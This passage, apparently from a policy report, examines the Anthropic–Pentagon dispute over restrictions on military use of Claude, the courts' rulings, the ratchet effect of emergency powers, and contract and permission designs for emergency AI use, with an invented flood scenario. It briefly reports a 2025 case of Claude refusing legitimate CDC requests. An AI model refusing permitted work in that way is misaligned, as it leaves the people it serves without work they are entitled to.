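Elected governments are accountable for war because voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a military campaign, but neither can remove Amodei or Musk. A military that buys from a dozen companies would also have to check each plan against a dozen sets of terms. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs President Donald Trump's agenda. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier that a mission depends on reserves control over lawful military uses.

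The Starlink dispute supports this view. Musk refused coverage around Crimea partly because he feared that Russia would escalate the war. Governments have diplomats and intelligence services to judge such a risk, whereas SpaceX had no special knowledge of it.

Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons is different because it concerns the company's own product. Anthropic trained Claude and studies how it fails, while a commander under pressure mainly sees fluent answers. Customers in a hurry may use a product without testing it properly, as American hospitals did with Epic's index. Makers of other equipment also set limits. An aircraft manufacturer can state the maximum load of a military transport plane without taking control of military decisions.

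This argument is weaker for the restriction on surveillance. A maker can report that its model collects too much data, but how closely a state may watch its citizens is mainly a political question. In his public statement in February, Amodei gave both the defence of democratic values and the technical limits as reasons. Knowing about a defect also doesn't by itself justify a veto. Anthropic could give the Pentagon its test results and leave the decision to officials, who test each new version themselves before using it.

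Still, a company may reasonably refuse to sell a product for a task it considers unsafe, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Such a refusal takes little power from the government when good alternatives exist. In February 2026, Claude was still one of the few models available on classified networks, so the Pentagon had some reason to worry about depending on Anthropic. But an official said that Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms and that other developers were close to doing so.

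Congress could settle much of this by writing rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that apply to every supplier. Albergotti quotes a Lawfare commentary criticising the fact that a defence secretary and a chief executive were instead setting these rules through "bilateral haggling".

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until the evening of the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would declare it a supply-chain risk. Or Hegseth might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

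Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

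The formal decision followed on 3 March, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. On 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. OpenAI had already announced its own deal with the Pentagon. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked what the measures meant for them, and Anthropic estimated it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

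### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon made two designations under two different laws, and each led to a separate court case. The federal court in California reviewed the designation made under Section 3252, an older procurement law. The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and it went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had assigned cases under that act to it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's opinion in detail.

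| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can be a supply-chain risk? | That of an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | That of "any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why did the department act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
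| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. The government had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. In court, it dropped that argument, conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, and relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin found no evidence that officials had seriously considered a milder measure, such as ending the contract. Michael assessed the risk, although the department's regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

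Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude and wrote that it remained free to choose another supplier. The government won on one constitutional claim and on claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges' interference in how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The majority held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and did not question the company's good intentions. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department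 cannot use the old version for ever, so the department could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse a lawful task. The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate and deceptive subversion. She thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

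The different definitions explain much of the disagreement, but not the courts' opposite findings about motive. The D.C. Circuit could point to the ultimatum, which threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected the clause and did not mention Anthropic's public statements. Lin relied on what officials wrote afterwards. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memorandum, Michael blamed the company's increasingly hostile tone in the press. Both motives probably played a part. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not the ban on unrelated business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis.

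The majority's point about new versions is partly reasonable, because training can make a model refuse legitimate work. This happened in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But every developer shapes its model through training, so the same reasoning could apply to any supplier that refuses a Pentagon demand. A defender of the ruling could reply that a supplier gives the department a reason to worry only once it has refused. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

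### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

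The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, particularly in a dispute over the military's choice of suppliers.

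Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's judgment bars it from enforcing the other designation. The White House had meanwhile discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA, part of the same department as the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos.

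## How often emergency uses last: the evidence for and against the ratchet effect

The ratchet effect is the claim that powers expanded in a crisis usually shrink afterward, but not all the way back. Individual cases can't settle whether it's true, because there are examples on both sides. England's exam model lasted four days after the results came out, while London's police kept their live feed from the congestion-charge cameras for 14 years. Testing the claim requires a theory of why powers would stay and a count of how often they do.

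### What Higgs claimed

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the best-known version of the ratchet argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew in the twentieth century, especially during the two world wars and the Great Depression. Higgs was more interested in the range of economic decisions the government could control than in how much it spent. Drafting soldiers or deciding who may buy rubber gives a government a new kind of authority, while hiring more soldiers at market wages just increases its spending.

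Higgs divided each episode into five stages: ordinary growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment and ordinary growth again. He accepted that the retrenchment was real and that government would have grown somewhat without any crisis. By his definition, a ratchet occurs only if government stays larger than its earlier trend would have made it, presumably until the next crisis.

Suppose an index of government authority stands at 100 and normally grows by 2 per cent a year, so that it would reach about 110 in five years. A war pushes it up to 150. If it falls to 108 by the fifth year, government is larger than before the war, but there has been no ratchet, because the index is below its pre-war trend. If it has only fallen to 120 by then and grows at the old rate afterwards, it will stay about 9 per cent above that trend.

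This test is stricter than asking whether a practice survived. London's police, for example, might have obtained wider access to the cameras even without the 2007 car bombs.

Higgs explained the expansion and the incomplete retrenchment separately. In a crisis, people want the government to act quickly and know too little to judge its plans, so officials have unusual freedom. They also have reason to prefer commands to taxes, because commands hide the cost. Taxes are visible to everyone, but much of the cost of conscription falls on the conscripts and never appears in the budget.

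After a crisis, the new agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts, and court rulings from the period remain in force. Higgs thought this explanation was incomplete and added that ideology also changes. People who have lived under controls find that the predicted disasters did not happen, since elections still took place and newspapers still appeared. Some of them have benefited from the new system. Officials have also become better at running it, and nobody has been learning how to manage without it.

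Ideas can also prevent an expansion. The American government did little during the economic crash of the 1890s because those in power believed it should not intervene.

Higgs's evidence concerned control of the American economy, so applying it to police cameras or AI models is an analogy. More recent work in the same tradition, Novak's *Endogenous Ratcheting* (2025), applies the idea to the current run of crises but concentrates on the size of the public sector. That measure could miss a police force's reuse of an old database, which may add almost nothing to public spending.

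### Must powers rise more easily than they fall?

After the attacks of September 2001, civil libertarians made a constitutional version of the argument. They said judges who defer to the president in an emergency overlook a long-term harm, which is that the president never gives back all the extra power. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule replied in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets such powers grow but keeps them from shrinking. They also thought the theory made implausible assumptions about the rationality of the people who consent to emergency changes.

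Posner and Vermeule attributed the growth of presidential power to long-term changes in technology and population rather than to a ratchet effect. They added that believers in the ratchet ignored opposing trends, such as the expansion of individual rights.

The history of American wartime measures gives some support to the case against the ratchet effect. The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006) pointed out that the government imprisoned more than 120,000 Japanese Americans in the Second World War, and argued that its measures after 2001 had been mild by comparison. If every emergency began where the last one had stopped, the government should have started with mass detention in 2001. But the essay appeared in June 2006, a month after the surveillance court's secret order on phone records, and comparing only visible measures will miss a shift from conspicuous powers to hidden ones.

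The ratchet effect also has plausible mechanisms. One is that legislators risk blame if they let a power lapse just before an attack. Canada's parliament and the US Congress have shown that reversal is possible, but a ratchet effect can exist even if some expansions are reversed, as long as expansions tend to be larger than the cuts that follow.

Posner and Vermeule's own explanation is also compatible with such a tendency. Cheaper cameras and computers made it likely that police would eventually read number plates on a large scale, but an emergency can still determine who gets access first and under which rules.

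### When a lasting change is an improvement

The legal scholar Mark Tushnet replied that emergencies matter because they provide new information and loosen political constraints. Politicians may then exploit the public's errors of judgement to push through policies they already wanted. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, agreed that emergencies make more things politically possible but objected to his pessimism. The American Civil War led to the end of slavery, and the Depression to social security. The need for workers in the Second World War brought women into industry, with lasting effects on relations between the sexes.

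They argued that a crisis can break up an unjust status quo and make people pay attention to dangers they had ignored. The September 2001 hijackings, for example, showed that airport security had wrongly assumed no hijacker would be willing to die. Politicians manipulate the public in ordinary times too, and people may follow public affairs more closely in an emergency.

Emancipation is their best example, because President Abraham Lincoln began it as a wartime order and a constitutional amendment then completed it and made it permanent. Social security also came from a public statute. But an improvised use of a database often involves no public decision, and people can't follow a programme more closely if they don't know it exists. The examples therefore show that crises can produce good laws, but they are weaker evidence about improvisations that simply continue.

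A hospital that discovers a better way to treat patients during an epidemic should keep it, so the share of emergency uses that last is not the share that went wrong. A study would have to assess the value of those uses separately.

### What happens after 850 states of emergency

Most of the international evidence concerns formal states of emergency, which usually give the executive extra powers and restrict some rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in the *Introduction* to their book *State of Emergency*, report that nine out of ten constitutions provide for a state of emergency. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, and 99 were under one at the same time in early May 2020.

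*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), a book chapter, measures how long countries took after 850 emergencies to return to their earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties. A "fair share" returned very rapidly. In some countries, the return takes very long and may never happen in practice. It was slower where the constitution gives the executive more power during an emergency.

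Many countries did go back to how things were before, which counts against a ratchet that operates everywhere. The same evidence also weakens the objection that a ratchet has no mechanism. If leaders who gain more power take longer to give it up, the size of the gain is probably part of the reason, although countries whose constitutions give leaders more power may differ in other ways too.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful. In these cases the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its powers or kept the emergency going past the constitutional time limit, so at most about 13 per cent overran that limit. The figure does not measure how often parliaments lawfully renewed emergencies, as France's did.

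In that study, autocracies were more likely than democracies to act unlawfully, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were instead substantially more likely among democracies. Surprisingly, better rule of law was associated with a higher risk. Part of the reason may be that countries with a strong rule of law have stricter constitutions, which are easier to break. That cannot be the whole reason, because more permissive emergency provisions were also associated with a higher risk.

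A country's rating can recover even if a particular emergency practice survives. Several of France's emergency powers, for example, survived in milder form. A police force could keep a new database for decades without much effect on its country's civil liberties score.

### Do emergencies damage democracy?

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Lührmann and Rooney had described the research earlier in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy using V-Dem's ratings, which come from more than 3,000 country experts, and matched 54 cases of serious decline with records of declared emergencies. They also allowed for other influences, including economic development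 and inequality.

A 75 per cent increase may still leave the risk of decline low. If a democracy's risk in a normal year were 2 per cent, the risk under an emergency would be 3.5 per cent, and the great majority of emergency years would still pass without a decline. The estimate also depends on how the researchers built their model. The first edition of *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) put the increase at 59 per cent.

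Causation is harder to establish. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step, in which case the plan causes both the emergency and the decline. The first edition acknowledged this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. The experts who rate a country may also lower its score partly because its government has declared an emergency.

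India is an example of the difficulty. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how emergency measures and constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 together effectively ended the special status of Jammu and Kashmir. The ruling party had promised this for decades, so the emergency powers gave it a way to do what it already wanted to do.

Lührmann and Rooney also reported that democracy collapsed in 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency. To show that emergencies make a decline more likely to end in collapse, one would need the collapse rate for declines without an emergency.

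### Burman on pandemic surveillance

In May 2020 many commentators expected pandemic tracking to become permanent. Burman (2020) disagreed in *Intrusive Pandemic-Era Monitoring Is the Same Old Surveillance State*. Burman, a researcher at Carnegie India, borrowed a test from Higgs and other historians of state power and asked whether governments had acquired new and lasting legal powers or were using old ones more aggressively.

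Burman concluded that the pandemic had mainly extended surveillance states that already existed. Taiwan combined its health insurance and immigration databases to identify people who needed testing or quarantine. Some Indian states traced contacts with phone records, video footage and location data. Few governments had changed their privacy laws, though Burman named Britain's Coronavirus Act as a notable exception.

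Burman also expected the extra monitoring to be hard to justify once the disease receded, whereas governments can always point to the possibility of another terrorist attack. The later closure of the contact-tracing apps in Singapore, Australia and elsewhere largely proved him right. Other pandemic uses of technology lasted, including French police drones and Epic's Deterioration Index. The apps were no longer needed when contact tracing stopped, but police could use the drones to watch demonstrations and hospitals could use the index to score other patients. A tool with other uses may therefore be more likely to outlast a crisis than one built for it, though these few well-known cases cannot establish that.

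His legal test is less reassuring than he suggests. A government that can rely on an existing power avoids the vote a new law would need and any expiry date that law might include. Singapore's police, for example, needed no new law to obtain data from the tracing app.

Burman also compared surveillance with lockdowns. Few people feared that governments would confine them to their homes for ever, since most would eventually rebel, and he saw no reason why permanent surveillance would be much easier to establish. One reason it would be easier is that people notice when they cannot leave the house, whereas a database like the Shin Bet's can go unnoticed for years.

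### Do people get used to emergency measures?

Higgs's argument about ideology implies that living with a measure makes people more willing to accept it. To test this, researchers need a comparison group that faced the same threat without the measure, because support might also rise if people became more afraid of the threat.

Poland created something close to this in September 2021, when it declared a state of emergency along a narrow strip of its border with Belarus, whose government was helping migrants to cross. The emergency, Poland's first under its constitution since martial law in 1981, restricted movement and assembly for residents of the strip. IGCC's *Will People Surrender Civil Liberties in Exchange for Action Against Migration* describes research on this border, but the question in its title is about a trade that people might make during a crisis. Evidence of habituation would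 be people still accepting restrictions after the reason for them had gone.

Researchers could measure habituation by surveying people just inside and just outside such a strip, before the emergency and again some years after it ended. If support for police checks rose from 40 to 55 per cent inside and from 40 to 50 per cent outside, the extra five percentage points would be the estimated effect of having lived with the checks. This estimate would be uncertain, since people inside probably also saw more migrants and soldiers.

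In the London poll on police use of the traffic cameras, support was high and many people thought the police already had full access. Familiarity may therefore increase support, but the poll cannot show whether people supported the plan because they thought it was normal. Experience can also reduce support, as it did with England's exam model.

### The uses that nobody remembers

Writers on emergency powers usually start from examples, and emergency uses that lasted are much easier to find than those that ended, because they have a budget, a manual and perhaps a court case. If a town hall used its parking cameras to count people in a food queue for two weeks in April 2020 and then stopped, probably nobody wrote about it.

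This selection problem can distort the apparent rate enormously. Let *r* be the true share of emergency uses that last, *a* the chance that a lasting use becomes known and *b* the chance that an abandoned one does. The share of known cases that lasted is then:

known share = *ra* / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*]

If 20 per cent of emergency uses last (*r*), and 80 per cent of those that last (*a*) but only 10 per cent of those that end (*b*) become famous, then lasting uses make up 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or two-thirds, of the famous cases. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that most emergency uses last, although four out of five end.

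Lists of cases can also undercount the uses that last. Secret programmes such as Stellar Wind may run for years without appearing on any list, and a use that ends in a public scandal is easier to remember than one that quietly becomes routine. Correcting properly for these effects would require knowing how large they are.

Official records do not yet show how often emergency uses last. Straub (2023) notes in *Privatsphäre*, a collection of essays on privacy since 2001, that nobody can even roughly quantify how much the burden of surveillance in Europe has changed since then.

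### A dataset that would settle the rate

Researchers could estimate the rate by listing every case of emergency repurposing in one crisis and following all of them, whether or not they became famous. A workable design would be:

1. Choose one crisis and a limited set of places, such as the pandemic in 20 cities.
2. Search purchase records, privacy assessments, waivers and suppliers' logs for tools that people used outside their intended purpose. Ask the organisations as well, since many improvisations leave no paperwork.
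3. Close the list before finding out which uses lasted.
4. Check each use after one, three and five years. Record whether it has stopped, continues for the same purpose or has gained a new one, and whether the organisation has deleted the data.
5. Have two people code each case independently, and assess separately whether the use did any good.

ICNL's *What Happens to Civic Space After COVID?* reports that its tracker recorded emergency pandemic measures in 175 countries. The tracker could provide leads, but a list of government measures would probably miss a hospital that used its software for a new purpose, or a police force that relied on powers it already had.

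The table below uses entirely invented figures to show how much the forgotten cases could matter. They assume 200 emergency uses, of which 48 became well known, and they match the calculation above at five years.

| Still in use after | 48 well-known cases | 152 forgotten cases | All 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44 (92%) | 56 (37%) | 100 (50%) |
| 3 years | 38 (79%) | 22 (14%) | 60 (30%) |
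| 5 years | 32 (67%) | 8 (5%) | 40 (20%) |

The share of emergency uses that appear to last also depends on when researchers check. A researcher who stopped after one year would report that half of the uses had lasted, even though many of those would end later.

Some organisations, particularly intelligence agencies, would refuse to answer. If researchers confirmed that 40 of the 200 uses had lasted but could not trace another 30, the true rate would lie between 20 per cent (if all 30 had ended) and 35 per cent (if all 30 had lasted). Publishing that range would be more honest than leaving out the 30, since the uses that are hardest to trace may also be the ones that last.

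Even a complete count would measure only how many emergency uses lasted. To test for a ratchet in Higgs's sense, researchers would also have to track similar places that the crisis barely affected. If police there had adopted the same drones or cameras by the fifth year, the emergency would only have made the change happen sooner.

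## How developers can plan for emergency use

A developer can prepare for emergency uses without knowing how many of them will last. Most of the work is far easier before a crisis, when nobody in danger is waiting for an answer.

### Before the crisis

Developers can start by listing the emergency uses a customer would plausibly attempt. Engineers can look at what data the system already takes in and ask who would want it in a flood, an epidemic or a riot. A model that counts cars can probably count people, and one that summarises hospital notes can be told to rank patients. The customer's emergency planners will think of uses the engineers would miss. Past cases can also help with the list. For example, police in Singapore, Australia and Germany obtained contact-tracing data.

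The list will be too long to test in full, so the developer should begin with likely uses in which a wrong answer could hurt someone. The main difficulty is getting realistic test data, since a city's cameras may not have recorded a flood for years. The test should also cover the whole task, because a chatbot can recognise distress and still fail to offer a helpline.

The developer should then publish where the system is unreliable. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells customers that its AI services are not intended for critical systems that may lead to serious injury or death. That warning may protect Amazon in court, but it covers almost every emergency, so it doesn't help a control room tell uses that work fairly well from uses that fail. A specific figure, such as the share of people a model misses after dark, would be more useful.

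Finally, the developer has to list the uses it will prohibit in all circumstances. A use belongs on the list if nobody could undo the harm, or if people would usually claim an emergency to excuse it. The list should be short, because people won't follow a long one.

Developers also need exact wording for the uses they prohibit. The principles accompanying OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026) rule out mass domestic surveillance for every partner, but define it partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. A government that authorised surveillance by emergency decree, with a few constraints, could argue that the ban did not apply.

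### What developers' published rules cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have published rules that mention emergencies or exceptions. The most detailed procedure in these rules is for giving users' data to the authorities, and it does not cover new uses of a model.

Under the data request policy that OpenAI (2026) put into force on 1 January, an American agency normally needs a warrant or its equivalent to obtain a user's conversations. The company may disclose data without one if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. The agency's request must:

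1. name the official making it;
2. describe the emergency;
3. explain why there is no time for the normal legal process;
4. specify the records;
5. explain how they would help to avert the emergency;
6. state the period they should cover.

OpenAI usually tells users before it discloses their data, but can delay the notice if warning them would be dangerous. The six requirements would be a good starting point for an emergency permission to use a model, though the policy does not require an outside reviewer to check the company's decision afterwards. Anthropic has a similar rule on emergency disclosure.

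Emergency requests from governments are still rare. OpenAI reported one for the second half of 2024, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 for the first half of 2026. Other government requests rose from 70 to 766 between the same periods, so the increase doesn't show that officials have started to overuse the emergency route.

OpenAI has also published its rule on reporting users to the police. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's head of global policy, described looser reporting criteria to Canada's government. By 28 April these criteria had become part of a general statement, *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026), with no end date. Software flags a conversation, a trained person reads it in context, and serious cases go to a deeper investigation. If the risk to others looks imminent and credible, the company notifies the police. Users can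 appeal against enforcement decisions such as a ban, but the statement describes no way to contest a report to the police.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, offer exceptions "case-by-case" for new uses of the models themselves. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. The policies require prior approval for police and national security work. They contain no faster route for emergencies and no standard expiry date.

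Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has no emergency exception either. It bans face recognition and tracking people without their consent, but Anthropic can agree different restrictions with some government customers. A qualified person must normally review an AI recommendation about someone's benefits or medical care before anyone acts on it. Where the law allows, customers can skip that review for certain decisions that wholly favour the person affected, such as granting a public benefit. This rule would suit a disaster well, because a city could pay flood relief quickly and still have a person check every refusal.

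Amazon has an emergency clause for its face recognition service, Rekognition. It requires an independent review, such as a court order, before anyone uses the service for sustained surveillance of a particular person, except in "exigent circumstances involving a threat of death or serious harm to a person". Users can act quickly because they can judge the urgency without asking Amazon. But the clause sets no time limit and requires no review once the danger has passed.

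Amazon has also suspended police use of Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. The exception is hard to apply because a search for a kidnapped child is both a missing-person case and a criminal investigation. Computer Weekly reported that when a Justice Department disclosure raised questions about the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation.

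In cybersecurity, developers have begun to arrange access to their models before attacks happen. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised models, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. A month later Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that brings models and on-site engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Although these are standing programmes rather than emergency clauses, a water company that has practised with a model is less likely to improvise with it during an attack.

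### Three ways to write the contract

A contract can prohibit a use outright, let the customer request an exception, or list emergency uses that both sides have agreed on and tested in advance.

| | Fixed prohibition | Exception on request | Uses agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, but the answer is always no | Hours or weeks, depending on who answers | Minutes, once someone confirms the conditions |
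| Risk of abuse | Users may break the rule secretly | Customers can press a tired official to agree | Users may stretch a listed use |
| Accountability | Anyone can read the rule | The decision may stay in private emails | The public can read the list and the test results |
| What it leaves behind | Nothing, unless users broke the rule | A decision that the next customer can cite | A tested use that may become routine |

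A fixed prohibition suits uses that should always be forbidden, but it can block harmless ones. A ban on tracking people without their consent, if read strictly, could prevent a search for an unconscious hiker, who cannot consent. A rescuer who thinks a life is at stake will probably ignore the ban, and then has a good reason to hide the use from the developer.

Developers that grant exceptions on request can respond to events that nobody foresaw. However, whoever asks may not have time to wait for an answer, as in the Pentagon's hypothetical missile attack, and outsiders may never learn what the two sides agreed. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its Pentagon contract, so outsiders could not check the protections against domestic surveillance that the company said it had negotiated.

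OpenAI also intends its decisions on national security work to create precedents and form a body of "case law", which should make the company more consistent. But courts usually publish their judgments, whereas OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations. A hurried exception could influence later decisions for years without any outsider knowing about it. American appeals courts label some rulings non-precedential, and developers could do the same with emergency decisions.

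Agreeing on uses in advance is the best design for emergencies that both the developer and the customer can foresee. It is fast because the slow work is already done, and the two sides negotiate limits when neither is desperate. But it costs money, and customers will want to list every use they can imagine. A listed use can also become routine unless the contract ties it to a defined event, such as an official flood warning.

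Most developers will need a few fixed prohibitions, a list of tested uses for likely emergencies, and exceptions on request for the rest. An exception for an untested use should last for hours, not days, because nobody yet knows how badly the model might do.

### A permission that ends by itself

If a model runs on the developer's servers, an emergency permission can be a small digital file that the customer's software attaches to each request. The developer signs the file cryptographically, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. It should contain or point to:

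- **A narrow purpose**, worded so that a stranger could tell whether a particular request fits.
- **A named issuer** at the developer, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
- **An independent reviewer**, who works for neither the developer nor the people using the model, and who can end the permission early.
- **A maximum duration**, with an exact time at which it ends.
- **A log** of who used the model, when, for what and with what result.

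The server checks the signature, the purpose and the time before it answers. After the permission's end time, it refuses every request. Nobody has to decide to stop, so no official risks blame for stopping. Continued use requires a new permission, which reverses the usual pressure on legislators to renew a power.

The more often a service makes these checks, the sooner the reviewer can end a permission. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system for identifying the owners of AI agents. If a service checks an agent's credentials at every call, cancelling them takes effect at the next call. If it checks only at login, someone could stay connected long after the reviewer has ended the permission.

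Disasters often cut networks as well. A device with a clock can enforce an end time offline, but it cannot receive a cancellation from the reviewer. The developer could therefore split a 72-hour permission into twelve files that last six hours each, which the device would download one at a time. A disconnected device would then stop within six hours of a cancellation, but it would also stop if the network failed for that long, possibly in the middle of a rescue. Longer-lasting files would reduce that risk but could let a disconnected device run longer after a cancellation.

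### Why one emergency switch is riskier

A developer could instead build a single emergency mode that lifts every restriction. Staff would have only one button to find, and the mode would work even in a disaster nobody had planned for.

A flood might require an exception to one rule out of ten, but a switch that turns on a general emergency mode would suspend the other nine as well. It would also make misuse harder to detect, because a search for a named person would break no rule. If the permission covered only searches for stranded people, that search would stand out in the log.

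The switch would also be harder to turn off. If five departments use it, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wanting more time when the deadline arrives, the chance that at least one will want more time is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. With separate permissions, a department that needs more time can apply for it while the others lose access.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows in a worked model that emergency permissions which look safe one at a time can be dangerous in combination. The reviewer therefore needs to see all the permissions that are in force together. The paper also recommends that emergency roles expire unless someone other than the holder renews them. To save time, a developer can prepare a bundle for each kind of disaster, so that one command issues three or four narrow permissions, each with its own end time.

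### An invented example: a city under water

The city, the developer and all the figures in this example are invented.

A city uses a model on the developer's servers to count vehicles and pedestrians at 200 junctions. The contract forbids other uses except, in an emergency, finding people stranded by a flood. The year before, the city and the developer had tested this use on footage from other cities, with the model set to raise an alert even when it was fairly unsure. In daytime footage, it flagged 85 per cent of the 200 clips that showed stranded people and 5 per cent of the 200 that did not. At night, it found people in only 41 per cent of 200 clips. The developer published these results.

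The river floods early on a Tuesday. At 06:10 the head of the city's control room requests the emergency use, stating its purpose, the area and the official responsible. The model was tested on footage from elsewhere, so the developer's duty manager first asks two dispatchers to compare its alerts with what they can see on 30 of the city's own cameras. The results look similar to those of the daytime test.

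**The permission.** At 07:00 the duty manager issues it:

| Term | What it says |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Show dispatchers images that may contain people stranded by the flood |
| Forbidden | Recognising faces, reading number plates, following anyone between cameras |
| Area | The 200 junctions |
| Reviewer | The city's independent auditor, who can read the log and cancel the permission |
| Change to the model | A lower threshold for alerts |
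| Duration | 72 hours, until 07:00 on Friday |

The lower threshold makes sense because a dispatcher can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, while a missed person may drown. If 20 of the 200 cameras have stranded people in view, the model should flag about 17 of those by day and raise nine false alarms among the other 180. Dispatchers then have about 26 images to check first instead of 200. After dark the model would flag only about eight of the 20, so people go back to watching the cameras themselves. Dispatchers never treat the lack of an alert as proof that a street is empty, because the model can miss people and the cameras can't see into houses.

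The permission expires at 07:00 on Friday, and the server rejects the next request. By then, rescuers have reached everyone they know of. If people had still been stranded, the city could have applied for a second permission on Thursday, with the log as evidence and a different manager to sign it.

On Friday afternoon the police ask for the model again, this time to find looters in the evacuated streets. The developer refuses because nobody has tested the model for this, and a camera can hardly distinguish a looter from a resident carrying out their own television. A false alarm could also now lead to an arrest. If 1,000 people pass the cameras and ten of them are looters, a model as accurate as the one in the daytime flood test would flag eight or nine looters and about 50 innocent people.

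The police are short of officers, and some shops will lose stock because of the refusal. The police can still patrol, and can request footage of a particular break-in through the usual legal route. If the city thinks the use is worthwhile, it can propose it for next year's list, so that the council can debate it and the developer can test it.

The expiry made this refusal easier because the model was off and the police had to ask. If the model had still been running, an officer in the control room might have just entered a different search.

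### Undoing the emergency use

The end of the permission does not complete the unwinding. The city and the developer still have to:

1. **Revoke access.** They cancel the permission files, the accounts they opened for volunteers and any video feed they set up for the control room.
2. **Restore the model.** The developer puts back the saved instructions and alert threshold, then reruns a fixed set of test clips. The results should match those from before the flood. If they do not, something is still different.
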